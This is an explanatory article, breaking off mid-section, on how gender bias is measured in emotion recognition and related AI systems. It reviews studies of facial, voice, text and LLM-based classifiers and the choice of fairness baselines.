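# Gender bias in emotion recognition, search engines, recommender systems and robots: the reported cases and what they show

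## The four technologies and how gender bias in them is measured

Gender bias in software is a systematic difference in how a system treats or portrays people according to their gender. Researchers, regulators and users have reported it in emotion recognition, search engines, recommender systems and robots. These technologies have little in common technically, and the bias can take a different form in each. An emotion recognition system may mislabel a smile, an image search may return few pictures of women, a recommender system may never show women a job advertisement, and a robot arm may reach for a man's photograph when given the word "doctor".

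### What goes in and what comes out

Emotion recognition software takes in a face, a voice, a piece of writing or a description of a situation, and assigns the person one or more emotion labels, such as "anger" or "happiness". Companies use it in customer service, smartwatches and language models, according to a warning from the Dutch data protection authority that MLex summarised in *Using AI for emotion recognition is 'risky,' Dutch privacy regulator warns* (2025). A large language model (LLM), which is trained on very large amounts of text and answers prompts in words, can label emotions without seeing a face. In *Gender Bias in Emotion Recognition by Large Language Models*, Herbert, Sun and colleagues (2025) gave LLMs a written caption about a person and the surroundings, and asked them to pick the most likely emotions from a list of 26.

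A search engine takes in a few words and returns a ranked list of pages or pictures. *Are All Genders Equal in the Eyes of Algorithms?* (Urchs, Thurner and colleagues, 2025) describes its three parts: crawlers that fetch web pages, an index that records which pages contain which terms, and a query processor that matches the user's words against the index and ranks the matches. Google's original ranking method, PageRank, scores a page by how often a surfer would land on it by following links at random and now and then jumping to a random page. Engines combine that score with other signals, such as how well the text fits the query and information about the user. If fewer sites link to women's pages, those pages rank lower, even if nobody wrote a rule about women.

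A recommender system selects items for a user without a query. It uses a record of what each user has clicked, played, bought or skipped, often compared with other people's records, to produce a ranked list of songs, jobs, posts or products. Streaming services, shops, job boards and social networks all use recommender systems. Ad delivery is the advertising version, in which the advertiser sets a target audience and the platform chooses which people within it see the advertisement. Users can only click on what the system offers them, and their clicks become new training data, so a small initial skew can grow through this feedback loop.

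Robots take in camera images, other sensor readings and often a spoken instruction, and produce movement or speech. They work in warehouses, hospitals, shops and homes. Some use a vision-language model, trained on images paired with text, to find the object or person named in an instruction, and these robots inherit the associations the model learned about women and men. A robot also has a body, and its makers can give it a name, voice or look that leads people to see it as female or male. This is called robot gendering, and part of the bias in it may lie in the people who interact with the robot.

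### Whether a face shows an emotion

Psychologists dispute how much a face reveals about what a person feels, which is a problem for emotion recognition even before any comparison of women and men. Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues (2019), in *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered*, concluded that people smile when happy and scowl when angry more often than chance would predict, but not reliably or specifically enough to diagnose an emotion from the face. They drew on a pooled analysis of 47 studies with 3,599 participants, in which the expected expression appeared in only 19% of emotional episodes on average. They also cite a field study of judo fighters who had just won a match. Only 25 of 119 produced the cheek-raising smile that supposedly marks real happiness, and contact with the audience predicted the smile better than reported happiness did. *Professional actors demonstrate variability,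 not stereotypical expressions* (2021) reports that actors photographed responding to written scenarios made moderately consistent faces only for fear, happiness and surprise.

The best recent evidence for the other side comes from Cowen, Brooks and colleagues (2024), who recorded 45,231 facial reactions to 2,185 short videos for *How emotion is experienced and expressed in multiple cultures*. Averaged over many viewers, the reactions accurately predicted the average reported feeling, with a correlation of 0.70 in the United States and 0.80 in Japan (1 would be perfect), but predictions from individual reactions were only modestly accurate. Participants were also instructed to "use your face expressively", and several of the researchers worked at Google or at Hume AI, a company that develops emotion-recognition technology. The two sides disagree less than they seem to, because the study gives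 little support for judging one person's feelings from their face, which is what an employer or a teacher would want to do.

Tests of emotion recognition usually have no access to the emotion a person felt, so they compare the system's labels with labels that human annotators chose. Barrett and colleagues point out that researchers often wrongly call such agreement "accuracy", and Herbert and colleagues are careful to speak of "apparent" emotion. Annotators may read the same smile as happier on a woman than on a man, an error known as annotation bias. A system can agree with them equally well on women and on men, so equal agreement does not rule out this bias.

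European lawmakers sided with the sceptics in the EU's AI Act, which since 2 February 2025 has banned systems that infer emotions at work or in education, except for medical and safety purposes. *Prohibited practices*, from the German regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, includes the example of a call centre that tracks its employees' anger by webcam and voice. *Recital 44*, on the European Commission's site, gives the reasons for the ban: limited reliability, lack of specificity and limited generalisability, the same criteria Barrett and colleagues had applied. It also cites the risk of discriminatory outcomes and the imbalance of power between the parties.

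The EU's ban on emotion recognition covers hiring and admissions, as the Future of Privacy Forum explains in *Red Lines under EU AI Act*, but only where the system uses biometric data such as a face or a voice. It does not apply to an employer that infers emotions from written text, or to a shop that scans its customers' faces. Biometric systems outside the ban count as high-risk and carry extra duties. An amendment has delayed those duties from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026).

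### Three measures

Most of the numerical evidence on what these systems do comes down to one of three subtractions. The accuracy gap compares how often a system is wrong:

accuracy gap = error rate for women − error rate for men

The gap is the error rate for women minus the error rate for men, so a positive figure means more mistakes about women. The best-known example comes from a related technology, software that classifies faces as female or male. Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested three commercial products in their 2018 study, Gender Shades. Gendered Innovations' *Facial Recognition*, a Stanford case study, reports that the products misclassified 35% of darker-skinned women and 12% of darker-skinned men, compared with 7% of lighter-skinned women and under 1% of lighter-skinned men. The gap was therefore 23 points among darker-skinned people and a little over 6 among lighter-skinned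 people, a difference that a single figure for all women would have hidden. A retest published in 2019 found that all three companies had improved on darker-skinned women, and that Microsoft's error rate for them had fallen below 2%. Products from Amazon and Kairos, tested for the first time, still showed gaps of 31 and 23 points between darker-skinned women and lighter-skinned men.

An accuracy gap of zero does not rule out bias either. Suppose an emotion system mislabels 20 of 100 women and 20 of 100 men, labeling the women's neutral faces "happy" and the men's "angry". The gap is zero, but a security guard who relies on the system will still treat the men worse.

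Search results and recommendations often have no right answer to be wrong about, so researchers count who appears:

representation gap = share of women shown − baseline

The baseline is whatever share counts as unbiased. A plain count gives the first picture and the hundredth equal weight. Because users look mostly at the top of the list, some studies weight each position by its exposure, the attention an item there is likely to get.

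A swap test changes only the gender stated in the input and compares the outputs:

swap difference = share of "woman" versions that get a given output − share of "man" versions that get it

Herbert and colleagues took 1,000 captions and rewrote each with the other gender, changing "man" to "woman" and "he" to "she". They also made a neutral version with words such as "adult" and "this person". If a model answers "sadness" for 240 of the 1,000 captions about a woman and for 200 of the same captions about a man, the swap difference is 24% − 20%, or 4 percentage points. This figure can hide how often the model changes its answer, because changes in opposite directions cancel. The difference of 40 captions could arise because 60 gained the label when the man became a woman and 20 lost it, which means the model changed its answer 80 times.

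In a swap test, the two inputs differ only in their gender words, so any difference in output beyond the model's ordinary randomness must come from those words. But the inputs are artificial, and the test does not show how often similar ones occur in real use. It is also far easier to run on text than on faces or voices, where changing the gender alters much else.

### The choice of baseline

Take an occupation in which 30% of workers are women, and an image search for it that returns 100 pictures of people, 20 of them women. Measured against the workforce, women are 10 points short. Measured against half and half, they are 30 points short. Both baselines point the same way here, and the disagreement is only about size. But the engine could just as well have returned other numbers:

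| Women in 100 results | Gap against the workforce (30%) | Gap against half and half (50%) |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | −10 points | −30 points |
| 30 | 0 | −20 points |
| 40 | +10 points | −10 points |

Two researchers can count the women in the same image search results correctly and still disagree about bias because they compare the count with different benchmarks. If the page shows 30 women, one researcher reports no bias and the other reports a large one. If it shows 40, the first finds women overrepresented and the second finds them underrepresented.

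More data can't settle which baseline to use, because the choice depends on one's view of what a search engine is for. Urchs and colleagues use two terms from the legal scholar Sandra Wachter and her co-authors. A system meets a "bias-preserving" standard if it reflects the world as it is without adding distortions, and a "bias-transforming" standard if it helps correct existing inequalities. Urchs and colleagues chose the bias-preserving standard. They argue that correcting inequalities requires a picture of the ideal world, that societies disagree about that picture, and that no dataset could record it.

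The workforce share is not a neutral benchmark, though the point about measurement is fair. Discrimination may have helped to produce the 30%, and a search engine that reproduces it exactly is judged unbiased while showing schoolchildren who search that the job belongs to men. Using the workforce share also means choosing a country, a year and a definition of who counts as a member of the occupation, while using an even split requires no workforce data.

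Swap tests have this problem too, even though two captions that differ only in gender seem to call for the same answer. Herbert and colleagues adopted an equal gender split for each emotion, reasoning that no objective distribution of emotions by gender exists. They described the split as a measuring framework, not a claim about how people express emotion, but it still assumes that the system should ignore gender. Few would object to that when a system guesses a stranger's mood from a caption, but someone who asks about heart attack symptoms may well want an answer that takes gender into account.

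A shortfall of women in search results can also arise by chance. If the 100 pictures were independent random draws from a workforce that is 30% female, the number of women would typically differ from 30 by 4 or 5, so a result of 20 would be unusual. With only 20 pictures, 4 women would also make 20%, but the typical difference would be about 10 percentage points, so the shortfall could easily be due to chance. Search results are not random draws, but this calculation is still a useful check on any study that relies on a single page of them.

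### Who is worse off

The same percentage can describe different kinds of harm. Unequal service affects a system's users, as when voice software misreads women more often than men or a job board shows women poorer listings. Unequal visibility affects the people the system lists or pictures, such as a female professor whose page ranks below those of less relevant men. Urchs and colleagues call fairness to the first group consumer fairness and fairness to the second provider fairness. A system can have one without the other. For example, women and men who search for a plumber may get identical, equally useful results that include no female plumbers.

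Stereotyped content is a separate problem that counting women and men does not detect. An image search for "scientist" could return 50 women and 50 men, with the men working at microscopes and the women smiling at the camera. The representation gap, measured against an equal split, would be zero. Urchs and colleagues cite 2022 work by Aleksandra Urman and Mykola Makhortykh, who found that text search results sexualise women, especially women from the global South. More results of that kind would increase women's representation but hardly improve how they are portrayed.

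### Two genders, often guessed

All three formulas cover only women and men. Gendered Innovations notes that many studies and systems still treat gender as binary. Often the data leave researchers little choice. Urchs and colleagues, for example, define gender as social, fluid and non-binary, but compare only women with men because their records of German professors did not allow any other comparison.

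The gender label is also often a guess. Researchers who have only names infer gender from the first name, and those who have only photographs infer it from the face. Herbert and colleagues used captions in which a vision-language model had labelled the person in each photograph "man" or "woman". Wrong labels need not affect a swap test, which overwrites the label anyway, but they do distort a measured accuracy gap. If the two groups are equally large and a fraction *m* of each is mislabelled at random, the measured gap shrinks to (1 − 2*m*) times the true one, so 10% mislabelling turns a 10-point gap into 8. The errors may not be random, though. If the software that guesses gender fails on the same faces as the software being tested, the measured gap can be too large or too small.

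A study that compares error rates only for cisgender women and men can miss much larger differences between other groups. In 2019 Morgan Klaus Scheuerman and colleagues ran 2,450 Instagram photographs through four commercial services that classify gender, and checked the output against the hashtags people had given themselves. According to Gendered Innovations, the services were wrong about 1.7% of cisgender women (women whose gender matches the sex on their birth record) and 2.4% of cisgender men, a gap of less than one percentage point in women's favour. They were wrong about 12.7% of transgender women and 29.5% of transgender men. For people who called themselves agender, genderqueer or non-binary, the error rate was 100%, because the services could only label people female or male.

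Gendered Innovations, citing the researcher Os Keyes, advises against rushing to add more transgender people to the training photographs, though this seems the natural fix, because transgender people have good reason to be uneasy about anyone collecting data on their faces.

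## Accuracy tests of emotion recognition on women's and men's faces, voices and writing

Researchers test accuracy by collecting faces, recordings or texts already labelled with an emotion, running a recogniser on them, and counting its mistakes separately for women and men. Earlier tests, such as Gender Shades, mostly found that other kinds of software made more mistakes about women. Tests of emotion recognition have tended to find more mistakes about men, but the tests on faces are small and contradict one another, and the strongest evidence comes from a single large study of writing.

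Researchers label the emotions in these tests in several ways. Some tell people which emotion to show and use the instruction as the label. Others ask onlookers what they see, or have trained coders record which facial muscles moved. A few ask the person what they felt. These methods can produce different labels for the same expression, and the choice of method can determine whether a gap between women and men appears.

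The better studies report separately how often a recogniser misses a sad person and how often it labels someone "sad" who isn't, because it can make different mistakes on women and men even when its error rates for them are equal.

### Faces

Domnich and Anbarjafari (2021), in *Responsible AI*, trained six neural networks on videos from the University of Tartu. The videos show 50 people, 18 women and 32 men, each displaying six emotions, once sincerely and once faked. Anger, disgust and contempt are hard to tell apart, so the researchers merged them into one label, "upset". They reserved the videos of five women and five men for testing.

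Five of the six networks did better on the women. Average accuracy across all six was 86% for women and 82% for men, but these figures overstate how well the networks recognised emotions. They treat each emotion as a separate yes-or-no question, so a network gets credit for answering "not sad" about a happy face. If only videos given the correct label are counted as right, accuracy calculated from the published results is 72% for women and 63% for men, an accuracy gap of about −8 points.

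When the videos showed some other emotion, the networks wrongly labelled 31% of the men's "upset", compared with 14% of the women's. They recognised happiness in 90% of the happy women and 70% of the happy men.

Ten people are far too few to support a general claim. Each gender supplied ten videos per emotion, so one video changes the recognition rate for an emotion by ten percentage points. Even if all 40 videos of each gender were independent, chance would typically produce a difference of about ten points between the two sets, and they weren't independent, because they came from only five people of each gender. The agreement between the six networks adds little, because all were tested on the same ten people. Men made up about two thirds of the people left for training, so this test doesn't support the idea that software does worse on whichever gender is less common in its training data.

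A larger test gave a divided answer. Pahl, Rieger and colleagues (2022), in *Female, white, 27?*, examined two programs that detect Action Units, the movements of particular facial muscles, such as the one that raises the cheeks. Trained coders label these movements without naming an emotion, which leaves less room for stereotypes about women and men. The score was F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls with both misses and false alarms:

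F1 = 2 × hits / (2 × hits + misses + false alarms)

OpenFace, a popular free toolkit, scored 0.35 on women and 0.40 on men. NISL2020, which had done well in a 2020 competition, scored 0.61 on women and 0.55 on men. Pahl and colleagues point out that women appeared in 53% of the frames in NISL2020's training footage, which may explain its higher score on women. They could not check for a similar imbalance in OpenFace's training data because they did not have all of it. They also had to use different video collections to test the two programs, so that neither was tested on footage it had learned from. The opposite results for women and men may therefore come from the test videos as much as from the programs.

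F1 also depends on how common an expression is. Suppose a program catches 80% of smiles and wrongly reports a smile in 20% of the frames without one, for women and men alike. If women smile in 50 of 100 frames, it scores 40 hits, 10 misses and 10 false alarms, and F1 is 0.80. If men smile in 20 of 100 frames, it scores 16 hits, 4 misses and 16 false alarms, and F1 is about 0.62. The men's score is lower only because they smile less often. This matters for NISL2020 because its higher score on women came entirely from two movements, the raised cheek and the pulled lip corner, which together make a smile.

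In the CK+ collection, Pahl and colleagues could score NISL2020 on both emotions and muscle movements for the same 81 women and 37 men. The program recognised emotions slightly better in women (0.44 against 0.40) but muscle movements slightly better in men (0.61 against 0.56), so the gender it favoured depended on which output was tested.

Other differences in the same study were much larger than the gender gap. NISL2020's score fell from 0.62 for people aged 15 to 24 to 0.30 for those aged 45 to 54. Some failures occurred before expression recognition began. In one collection with a dark background, the face detector found a face in only 20% of the frames showing African-American women and 7% of those showing African-American men, compared with more than 98% for everyone else. A score computed only on detected faces therefore excludes most of the frames showing African-Americans in that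 collection.

In *The Power of Properties*, Büchner, Penzel and colleagues (2024) studied what drives the output of two widely used models, HSEmotion-7 and ResidualMaskNet, rather than counting their mistakes. According to the University of Jena's *The gender view of AI*, 36 healthy volunteers acted out the emotions on camera, sometimes with electrodes on their faces, and the group added 3D scans of 36 patients with paralysis on one side of the face. One model's signal for "happy" was stronger on average for women, and the other gave "disgust" a lower weight for men.

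The labels in this test were the emotions that people were told to show, so annotators' stereotypes could not affect them. But the instructions did not control how strongly people showed each emotion. The women may have smiled more broadly than the men, in which case a stronger "happy" signal for women would be correct.

A newer comparison, *Faces of Fairness* (2025), scored a range of models on four measures of fairness. Race produced the largest disparities and age generally the smallest, with gender usually in between, a different order from the one Pahl and colleagues found. The largest gender disparities were in ViT, which uses the transformer design that also underlies LLMs, and CLIP, a vision-language model. Older designs such as ResNet and XceptionNet had the smallest overall bias. Switching to a more modern model evidently does not reliably remove a gender gap.

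### Voices and faces on video

Multimodal LLMs accept audio and video as well as text, and a researcher can ask one in plain words to rate a speaker. Licht (2026), in *Computational emotion analysis with multimodal LLMs*, tested how well eight such models rate emotional arousal, meaning how animated or intense a speaker appears, regardless of whether the emotion is pleasant. The test used clips of actors speaking two fixed sentences and clips of members of the Canadian House of Commons in real debates. It compared the models' ratings with the average ratings of human viewers.

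Licht tested five of the models for gender bias by calculating each model's average error (its rating minus the human rating) separately for women and men, then subtracting the men's average from the women's. A positive result means that the model rates women as more aroused, relative to men, than human viewers do. The ratings run from 0 to 1. The correlations in the last two columns come from the parliamentary speeches.

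| Model | Gap, acted clips | Gap, parliament | Correlation with human ratings, women | Correlation with human ratings, men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | +0.011 | +0.034 | 0.328 | 0.420 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.066 | +0.031 | 0.365 | 0.439 |
| Qwen 3 Omni Thinking | +0.002 | +0.028 | 0.283 | 0.408 |
| Qwen 3 Omni Instruct | +0.080 | +0.024 | 0.339 | 0.409 |
| Qwen 2.5 Omni 7B | +0.049 | −0.039 | 0.205 | 0.328 |

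In parliamentary speeches, the gap was about 0.03 for four models, or roughly a quarter of a point on the nine-point scale they used. The fifth model showed a gap in the opposite direction. The typical error on a single speech was about five times as large as the 0.03 gap, so the gap would hardly be noticeable in any one rating. But a researcher who averages thousands of speeches could mistake it for a real difference between female and male politicians.

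Licht's main test can also overstate the statistical evidence for the gap. It compares 120 resampled estimates for each gender, and p-values from such a test shrink as more samples are drawn, even though no new speakers enter the data. For Gemini 3 Flash Preview on the acted clips, that test gives a p-value below 0.001, while an ordinary regression on the same clips gives 0.46. Licht also ran a stricter check that allows for the small number of actors, since only 12 of the collection's 24 were in the test. Only two of the five gaps on acted clips passed this check, those of Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen 3 Omni Instruct. The evidence for the parliamentary gaps in the table comes from the resampling test.

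All five models' estimates correlated less closely with the human ratings for women than for men. Most of the models underestimated men's arousal on average, but they were better at distinguishing heated speeches from calm ones when the speaker was a man. Part of this difference may come from the speeches themselves, because a correlation also depends on how much the ratings vary within each group. Which gender fares worse depends on whether a user needs accurate arousal levels or an accurate ranking of speeches by arousal.

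Human viewers may also be biased. They rated the female actors' intensity 0.055 higher than the men's for the same sentence, emotion and instructed strength. Either the women performed more intensely, or the viewers perceived women as more emotional. It is impossible to tell which from Licht's data, because nobody knows how intense the performances truly were. If the viewers were biased, a model with a positive gap adds its own bias to theirs.

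### Writing

The largest test, reported in *Automatic Classifiers Underdetect Emotions Expressed by Men* (Smirnov, Aroyehun and colleagues, 2026), relies on writers' own reports of their emotions and gender instead of onlookers' judgements. It uses posts from TalkLife, a social network where people share how they feel and tag each post with a mood. After removing very short and very long posts, the researchers had 1,711,514 posts, written between 2011 and 2019 by 146,883 people who gave their gender as female or male. They chose 16 tags, such as "lonely", "furious" and "excited", and grouped them into five emotions and then into positive and negative.

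The study focused on nine classifiers. Three were dictionaries, which score a text by looking up its words in a list, and six were neural networks trained to label text. The researchers registered their hypotheses and significance thresholds in advance, so they could not pick a favourable test afterwards. One hypothesis was that the classifiers might be less accurate for women, because many training datasets contain less material about them. A competing hypothesis was that they might be less accurate for men, because women express emotion more openly on average and men report more difficulty describing their feelings.

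They counted two kinds of error. In a valence error, the classifier labels a positive post negative or a negative post positive. In a salience error, it labels a post neutral when the author tagged it with a feeling. The rate for each kind excludes posts with the other kind of error. If a classifier labels 100 of 300 sad posts positive, 100 neutral and 100 negative, its valence error rate is 100 out of 200, or 50%. Its salience error rate is also 50%, but its total error rate is 200 out of 300, or 67%.

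The valence errors were higher for men almost everywhere:

- in 18 of 18 combinations of classifier and sentiment
- in 43 of 45 combinations of classifier and emotion
- in 115 of 144 combinations of classifier and mood tag

These counts include only differences that passed the registered thresholds. Errors were never significantly higher for women. The closest to an exception was one dictionary, the NRC lexicon, which seemed to return "neutral" more often for women's negative posts, but the difference fell short of the threshold.

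At every level, including emotions and mood tags, the classifier only had to get positive or negative right, so labelling an angry post "sad" did not count as a mistake. Smirnov and colleagues suspect that a test of finer distinctions would show more errors and a larger bias. The 18, 45 and 144 combinations divide the same posts in different ways, so they can't count as separate confirmations.

With 1.7 million posts, even a trivial difference can pass a strict significance test. The test also treated every post as independent, although the average user wrote nearly twelve of them. The differences are impressively consistent in direction, but this does not show how large they are, so the researchers built a separate measure of size.

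### The bias attribution factor

Social scientists often run a classifier over posts from two groups, or from the same platform in two different months, to compare how common an emotion is in each. Smirnov and colleagues asked how large a difference could appear if the emotion were equally common in both sets of posts and only the writers' gender differed.

Suppose a share *f* of women and the same share *f* of men express sadness. The classifier misses a fraction *e* of the women's sadness and a larger fraction *e* + Δ of the men's. It then detects:

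among women: *f* × (1 − *e*)

among men: *f* × (1 − *e* − Δ)

The bias attribution factor is the relative difference between the two:

factor = (1 − *e*) / (1 − *e* − Δ) − 1 = Δ / (1 − *e* − Δ)

The true level *f* cancels out. If *f* = 30%, *e* = 40% and Δ = 5 points, the classifier labels 18% of women and 16.5% of men as sad. A researcher would report that sadness is about 9% more common among women (18 / 16.5 ≈ 1.09), although it is equally common in both groups.

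Weak classifiers are dangerous in this respect because, by the formula, the same five-point difference produces a larger factor. If a classifier misses 70% of the women's sadness and 75% of the men's, it finds sadness in 9% of women and 7.5% of men, and the factor rises to 20%.

In the TalkLife data, the factor exceeded 10% in 48% of the combinations of model and mood tag, with a maximum of about 50%. "Excited" had the highest average, followed by "furious". "Annoyed" had the lowest, just below "angry" and "frustrated". Because anger-related tags were at both ends of the ranking, the results do not support a simple explanation based on men and anger.

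These figures describe a comparison between a group made up only of women and one made up only of men, which is rare in practice. For a mixed group in which women are a share *w*, the detected level is proportional to 1 + factor × *w*. If the share of women on a platform rises from *w*₁ to *w*₂ while everyone's feelings stay the same, the apparent change is:

apparent change = (1 + factor × *w*₂) / (1 + factor × *w*₁) − 1

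The last column below applies this formula to a platform where women go from 40% to 60% of the writers, already a large swing.

| Mood tag | Average factor (women only against men only) | Apparent rise when women go from 40% to 60% |
|---|---|---|
| Excited | 23.7% | 4.3% |
| Furious | 16.6% | 3.1% |
| Lonely | 15.5% | 2.9% |
| Anxious | 12.4% | 2.4% |
| Sad | 8.6% | 1.7% |
| Angry | 5.3% | 1.0% |
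| Annoyed | 3.8% | 0.7% |

Smirnov and colleagues argue that this bias could explain changes as large as those researchers commonly measure on social media. For comparison, they cite a 20% rise in anxiety around the election of a Spanish prime minister, a 40% rise in sadness in the United States after the basketball player Kobe Bryant died, and an 80% rise in anger in Germany after the Hanau shootings. Their argument seems too strong for events like these, because the gender mix of people posting would have to shift enormously to raise measured sadness by 40%. If the mix stays constant, the bias produces no apparent change.

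The worry is more justified when a study compares two communities. If women were 10% of the writers on one forum and 90% on another, the average bias for "excited" would make the forums appear to differ by about 19%, even if there were no real difference between them.

### Large language models

Smirnov and colleagues also ran nine LLMs on the posts, and all nine made more errors on men's writing, in both valence and salience. These results are exploratory because the registered plan did not include LLMs. To protect users' privacy, the researchers ran only models they could download to their own computers, so they tested no large commercial model. The nine included small models from OpenAI, Google and Meta, and the largest of the nine had 30 billion parameters. The researchers used the same simple prompt throughout.

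The finding may not carry over to the systems most people now use. A stronger model might close the gap by picking up subtler signs of feeling in terse posts, or it might learn the same patterns from more text. The study covers only English, and it leaves out users who stated a gender other than male or female because there were too few of them.

The classifiers received only the text of each post and were not told the writer's gender. The test therefore measures something different from stereotyping by name or pronoun, which LLMs also show when a prompt states a person's gender. A system that completely ignored stated gender could still misread men more often than women.

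### Labels from observers and labels from the writer

Most collections of emotional text are labelled by annotators who never met the writer. Smirnov and colleagues used a second dataset, enISEAR, to test whether such annotators are themselves worse at recognising men's emotions than women's. Its creators asked people to describe an event in which they had felt a given emotion. They then removed the emotion word from each description and asked five readers to choose it from seven options.

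The readers' labels were wrong 27.8% of the time for men's descriptions and 23.6% of the time for women's. When the majority choice of the five readers was used, the error rates were 23.4% for men's descriptions and 18.2% for women's. The second difference is only just significant at the usual threshold (p = 0.047), partly because there were only 1,001 descriptions. The study is much smaller than the TalkLife one, but it found a difference in the same direction with different writers and a different task.

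These numbers show how an ordinary benchmark can hide a gap in accuracy between women and men. A classifier that always reproduced the readers' majority label would be 100% accurate for both groups when tested against those labels, so the gap would be zero. Tested against what the writers felt, the same classifier would be wrong about 18.2% of the women and 23.4% of the men, a gap of −5.2 points. The first test counts the readers' mistakes as correct answers, and a developer who trains software on the same kind of label will teach it to repeat them.

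Annotation bias can also make software seem more accurate for one gender when it isn't. *Understanding and Mitigating Annotation Bias in Facial Expression Recognition* (2021) cites psychological studies in which raters saw women as happier than men and spotted anger faster on male faces. If annotators label a woman's neutral face "happy" and the software correctly returns "neutral", the test counts the correct answer as an error. *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?* (2025) cites evidence that people of the same age, gender or culture tend to agree more in how they express and interpret emotion, so labels from a mostly male group of annotators could be a poor standard for women's writing.

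Self-reports are flawed too, because a mood tag describes the writer and not necessarily the text. Someone who feels lonely may post a cheerful question about a video game and tag it "lonely". No reader could tell that from the words, and if men write such posts more often, their error rate rises for reasons unrelated to the classifier. The enISEAR check weakens this objection, because its writers set out to describe an emotional event and readers still did worse on the men's texts. The objection still has some force, since men may describe such events with fewer clues to the emotion.

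Two explanations remain. Human annotators may overlook signs of emotion in men's writing, and software trained on their labels may learn to do the same. Or the signs may often be missing, so that people and software fail for the same reason. The dictionaries also made more errors on men, even though they use word lists and weren't trained on annotated posts, which is some evidence that the first explanation is incomplete. But the lists reflect human judgments about which words are emotional, and those judgments might fit women's vocabulary better.

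### Why the direction differs between studies

Much of the evidence fits the idea that women, on average, express emotion more visibly or explicitly than men. This would explain the stronger "happy" signal in the Jena study and the lower error rates on women's posts. Smirnov and colleagues cite two earlier results that also fit it. In 2018 Mike Thelwall found it easier to predict TripAdvisor ratings from women's reviews, and a 2024 study of speech emotion recognition found higher accuracy for women's voices.

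Clearer expression can't explain OpenFace's better score on men, or NISL2020's split between emotions and muscle movements. Training data can override the effect of clearer expression. *Gender Stereotyping Impact in Facial Expression Recognition* (2022) reports that when researchers skewed the training photographs against angry women, the model recognised anger 29 percentage points more often in men. The gap for anger varied by almost 50 points across all the mixes they tried. A gap of about 30 points can also appear without deliberate skewing. Domnich and Anbarjafari's networks recognised sadness, on average, in 67% of the sad women's videos and 37% of the sad men's, though each gender supplied only ten such videos. The overall gaps in Pahl and colleagues' test were far smaller, so milder differences between training sets could explain the reversal there.

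The gap in accuracy between women and men also depends on the emotion. In Domnich and Anbarjafari's test, the networks recognised happiness and sadness more often in women, and surprise and the merged "upset" label more often in men. The same software could therefore be more accurate for women on a benchmark of mostly smiling faces and more accurate for men on one of mostly scowling faces. An overall gap is an average weighted by the mix of emotions in the benchmark, and few workplaces, clinics or shops have the same mix.

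The face studies use small samples, and their software, videos and scores all differ from one study to the next. This is enough to explain why they reach opposite results. The result for writing deserves more confidence because it held across dictionaries, trained classifiers and small LLMs on a very large set of posts. However, it covers only English posts on one support network and should not be generalized to faces or voices.

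### From an accuracy gap to harm

The harm a mistake does depends on how the software is used. Smirnov and colleagues worry most about mental health services, where software that misses men's distress could leave them without help. Suppose a service scans posts from 1,000 distressed women and 1,000 distressed men, and misses 20% of the women and 25% of the men. It overlooks 50 more men than women. This difference may do almost no harm if a counsellor reads every post anyway, but those 50 men may be seriously harmed if the software decides who gets a call.

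Being misread can also be an advantage. If an employer's monitoring software recognizes women's emotions more accurately, it watches women more closely, and a man whose frustration it misses may be better off than a female colleague whose frustration it detects. Smirnov and colleagues also warn that software that finds emotion more readily in women's writing may reinforce the old association between women and emotionality.

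False alarms cause different harm from misses, and how serious it is depends on how the label is used. The networks in Domnich and Anbarjafari's test wrongly labelled men "upset" about twice as often as women. A helpline acting on that label might offer calm men unneeded support more often than calm women. If a security guard acted on it, the accuracy gap would be the same, but being stopped is a worse harm than being offered unneeded support.

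A small gender gap also does not show that a model is safe to use. The best model on Licht's parliamentary speeches reached a correlation of 0.456 with human ratings. That is too weak to support decisions about individual speakers of either gender, and removing the gender difference of 0.03 would not change this.

A model's gap in the laboratory also does not predict its gap in use. Qwen 3 Omni Instruct had the largest gap on the acted clips, 0.080, and the smallest in parliament, 0.024. Qwen 2.5 Omni 7B rated women as more aroused than human viewers did on the acted clips but less aroused in parliament, so a company that had checked it only on actors would have corrected for the bias in the wrong direction.

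## Tests that change only the stated gender

The classifiers that Smirnov and colleagues tested misclassified men's posts more often than women's, which could be because of the classifiers or because of how men write. A swap test removes this ambiguity by changing only the stated gender in a text. If the answers differ, though, the test does not show which one is right.

Changing only the stated gender takes some care. *EQUITRIAGE* (2026), an audit of LLMs that sort emergency patients by urgency, excludes 22 cases from the swaps, including pregnancies and testicular complaints, because they would make no medical sense with the gender changed. It also changes the gender word and the patient's name separately, since a name can carry associations of its own.

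Changing a person's stated gender sometimes unavoidably changes something else too. *Language Models Show a "Women-Are-Wonderful" Effect in Blame Attribution* (2026), which reports a bias in women's favour, uses real posts about personal conflicts, each in four versions covering every combination of the two people's genders. In one post, a man complains that his boyfriend drops used contact lenses around the home. Changing one partner's gender also turns a gay couple into a straight one, so a different verdict could be a response to the partner's gender or to the couple's sexual orientation.

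### Emotion tests before 2025

In 2018, 50 teams entered a competition to rate the intensity of emotion in tweets on a scale from 0 to 1. For *Examining Gender and Race Bias in Two Hundred Sentiment Analysis Systems*, Kiritchenko and Mohammad (2018) had the teams run their 219 systems on a second set of 8,640 sentences, and revealed its purpose only afterwards. They had built the sentences from 11 templates, filled in with an emotion word and a person, as in "My daughter feels devastated" and "My son feels devastated". Each system produced 1,584 pairs of scores, and they used a paired test to check whether sentences about one gender consistently scored higher.

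| Feeling rated | Systems scoring women higher | Systems scoring men higher | No significant difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anger | 21 | 13 | 12 |
| Fear | 12 | 23 | 11 |
| Joy | 25 | 8 | 12 |
| Sadness | 18 | 16 | 12 |
| Positivity | 22 | 9 | 5 |

About three quarters of the systems favoured one gender, but not all favoured the same one. The differences were small, averaging 0.03 or less in the systems with a significant bias, although changing a single word could move a score by as much as 0.34.

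In the systems with no significant difference, changing the gender moved scores on the four emotions by an average of 0.04 to 0.05, about twice as much as in the other systems. The changes went in both directions, so they cancelled out. Most of these systems also did poorly on the real tweets.

Plaza-del-Arco, Cercas Curry and colleagues (2024), in *Angry Men, Sad Women*, found much larger differences in LLMs. They took 7,586 events from an international survey in which people described times they had felt a particular emotion. They told five models (three sizes of Llama 2, GPT-4 and Mistral 7B) to answer as a woman or as a man and name the main emotion they would feel. In nearly 213,000 usable answers, the models gave "anger" 13,173 times as men and 7,042 times as women, and "sadness" 6,886 times as men and 10,635 times as women. Llama 2 70B answered "anger" about five times as often as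 a man than as a woman, while Mistral showed the smallest differences.

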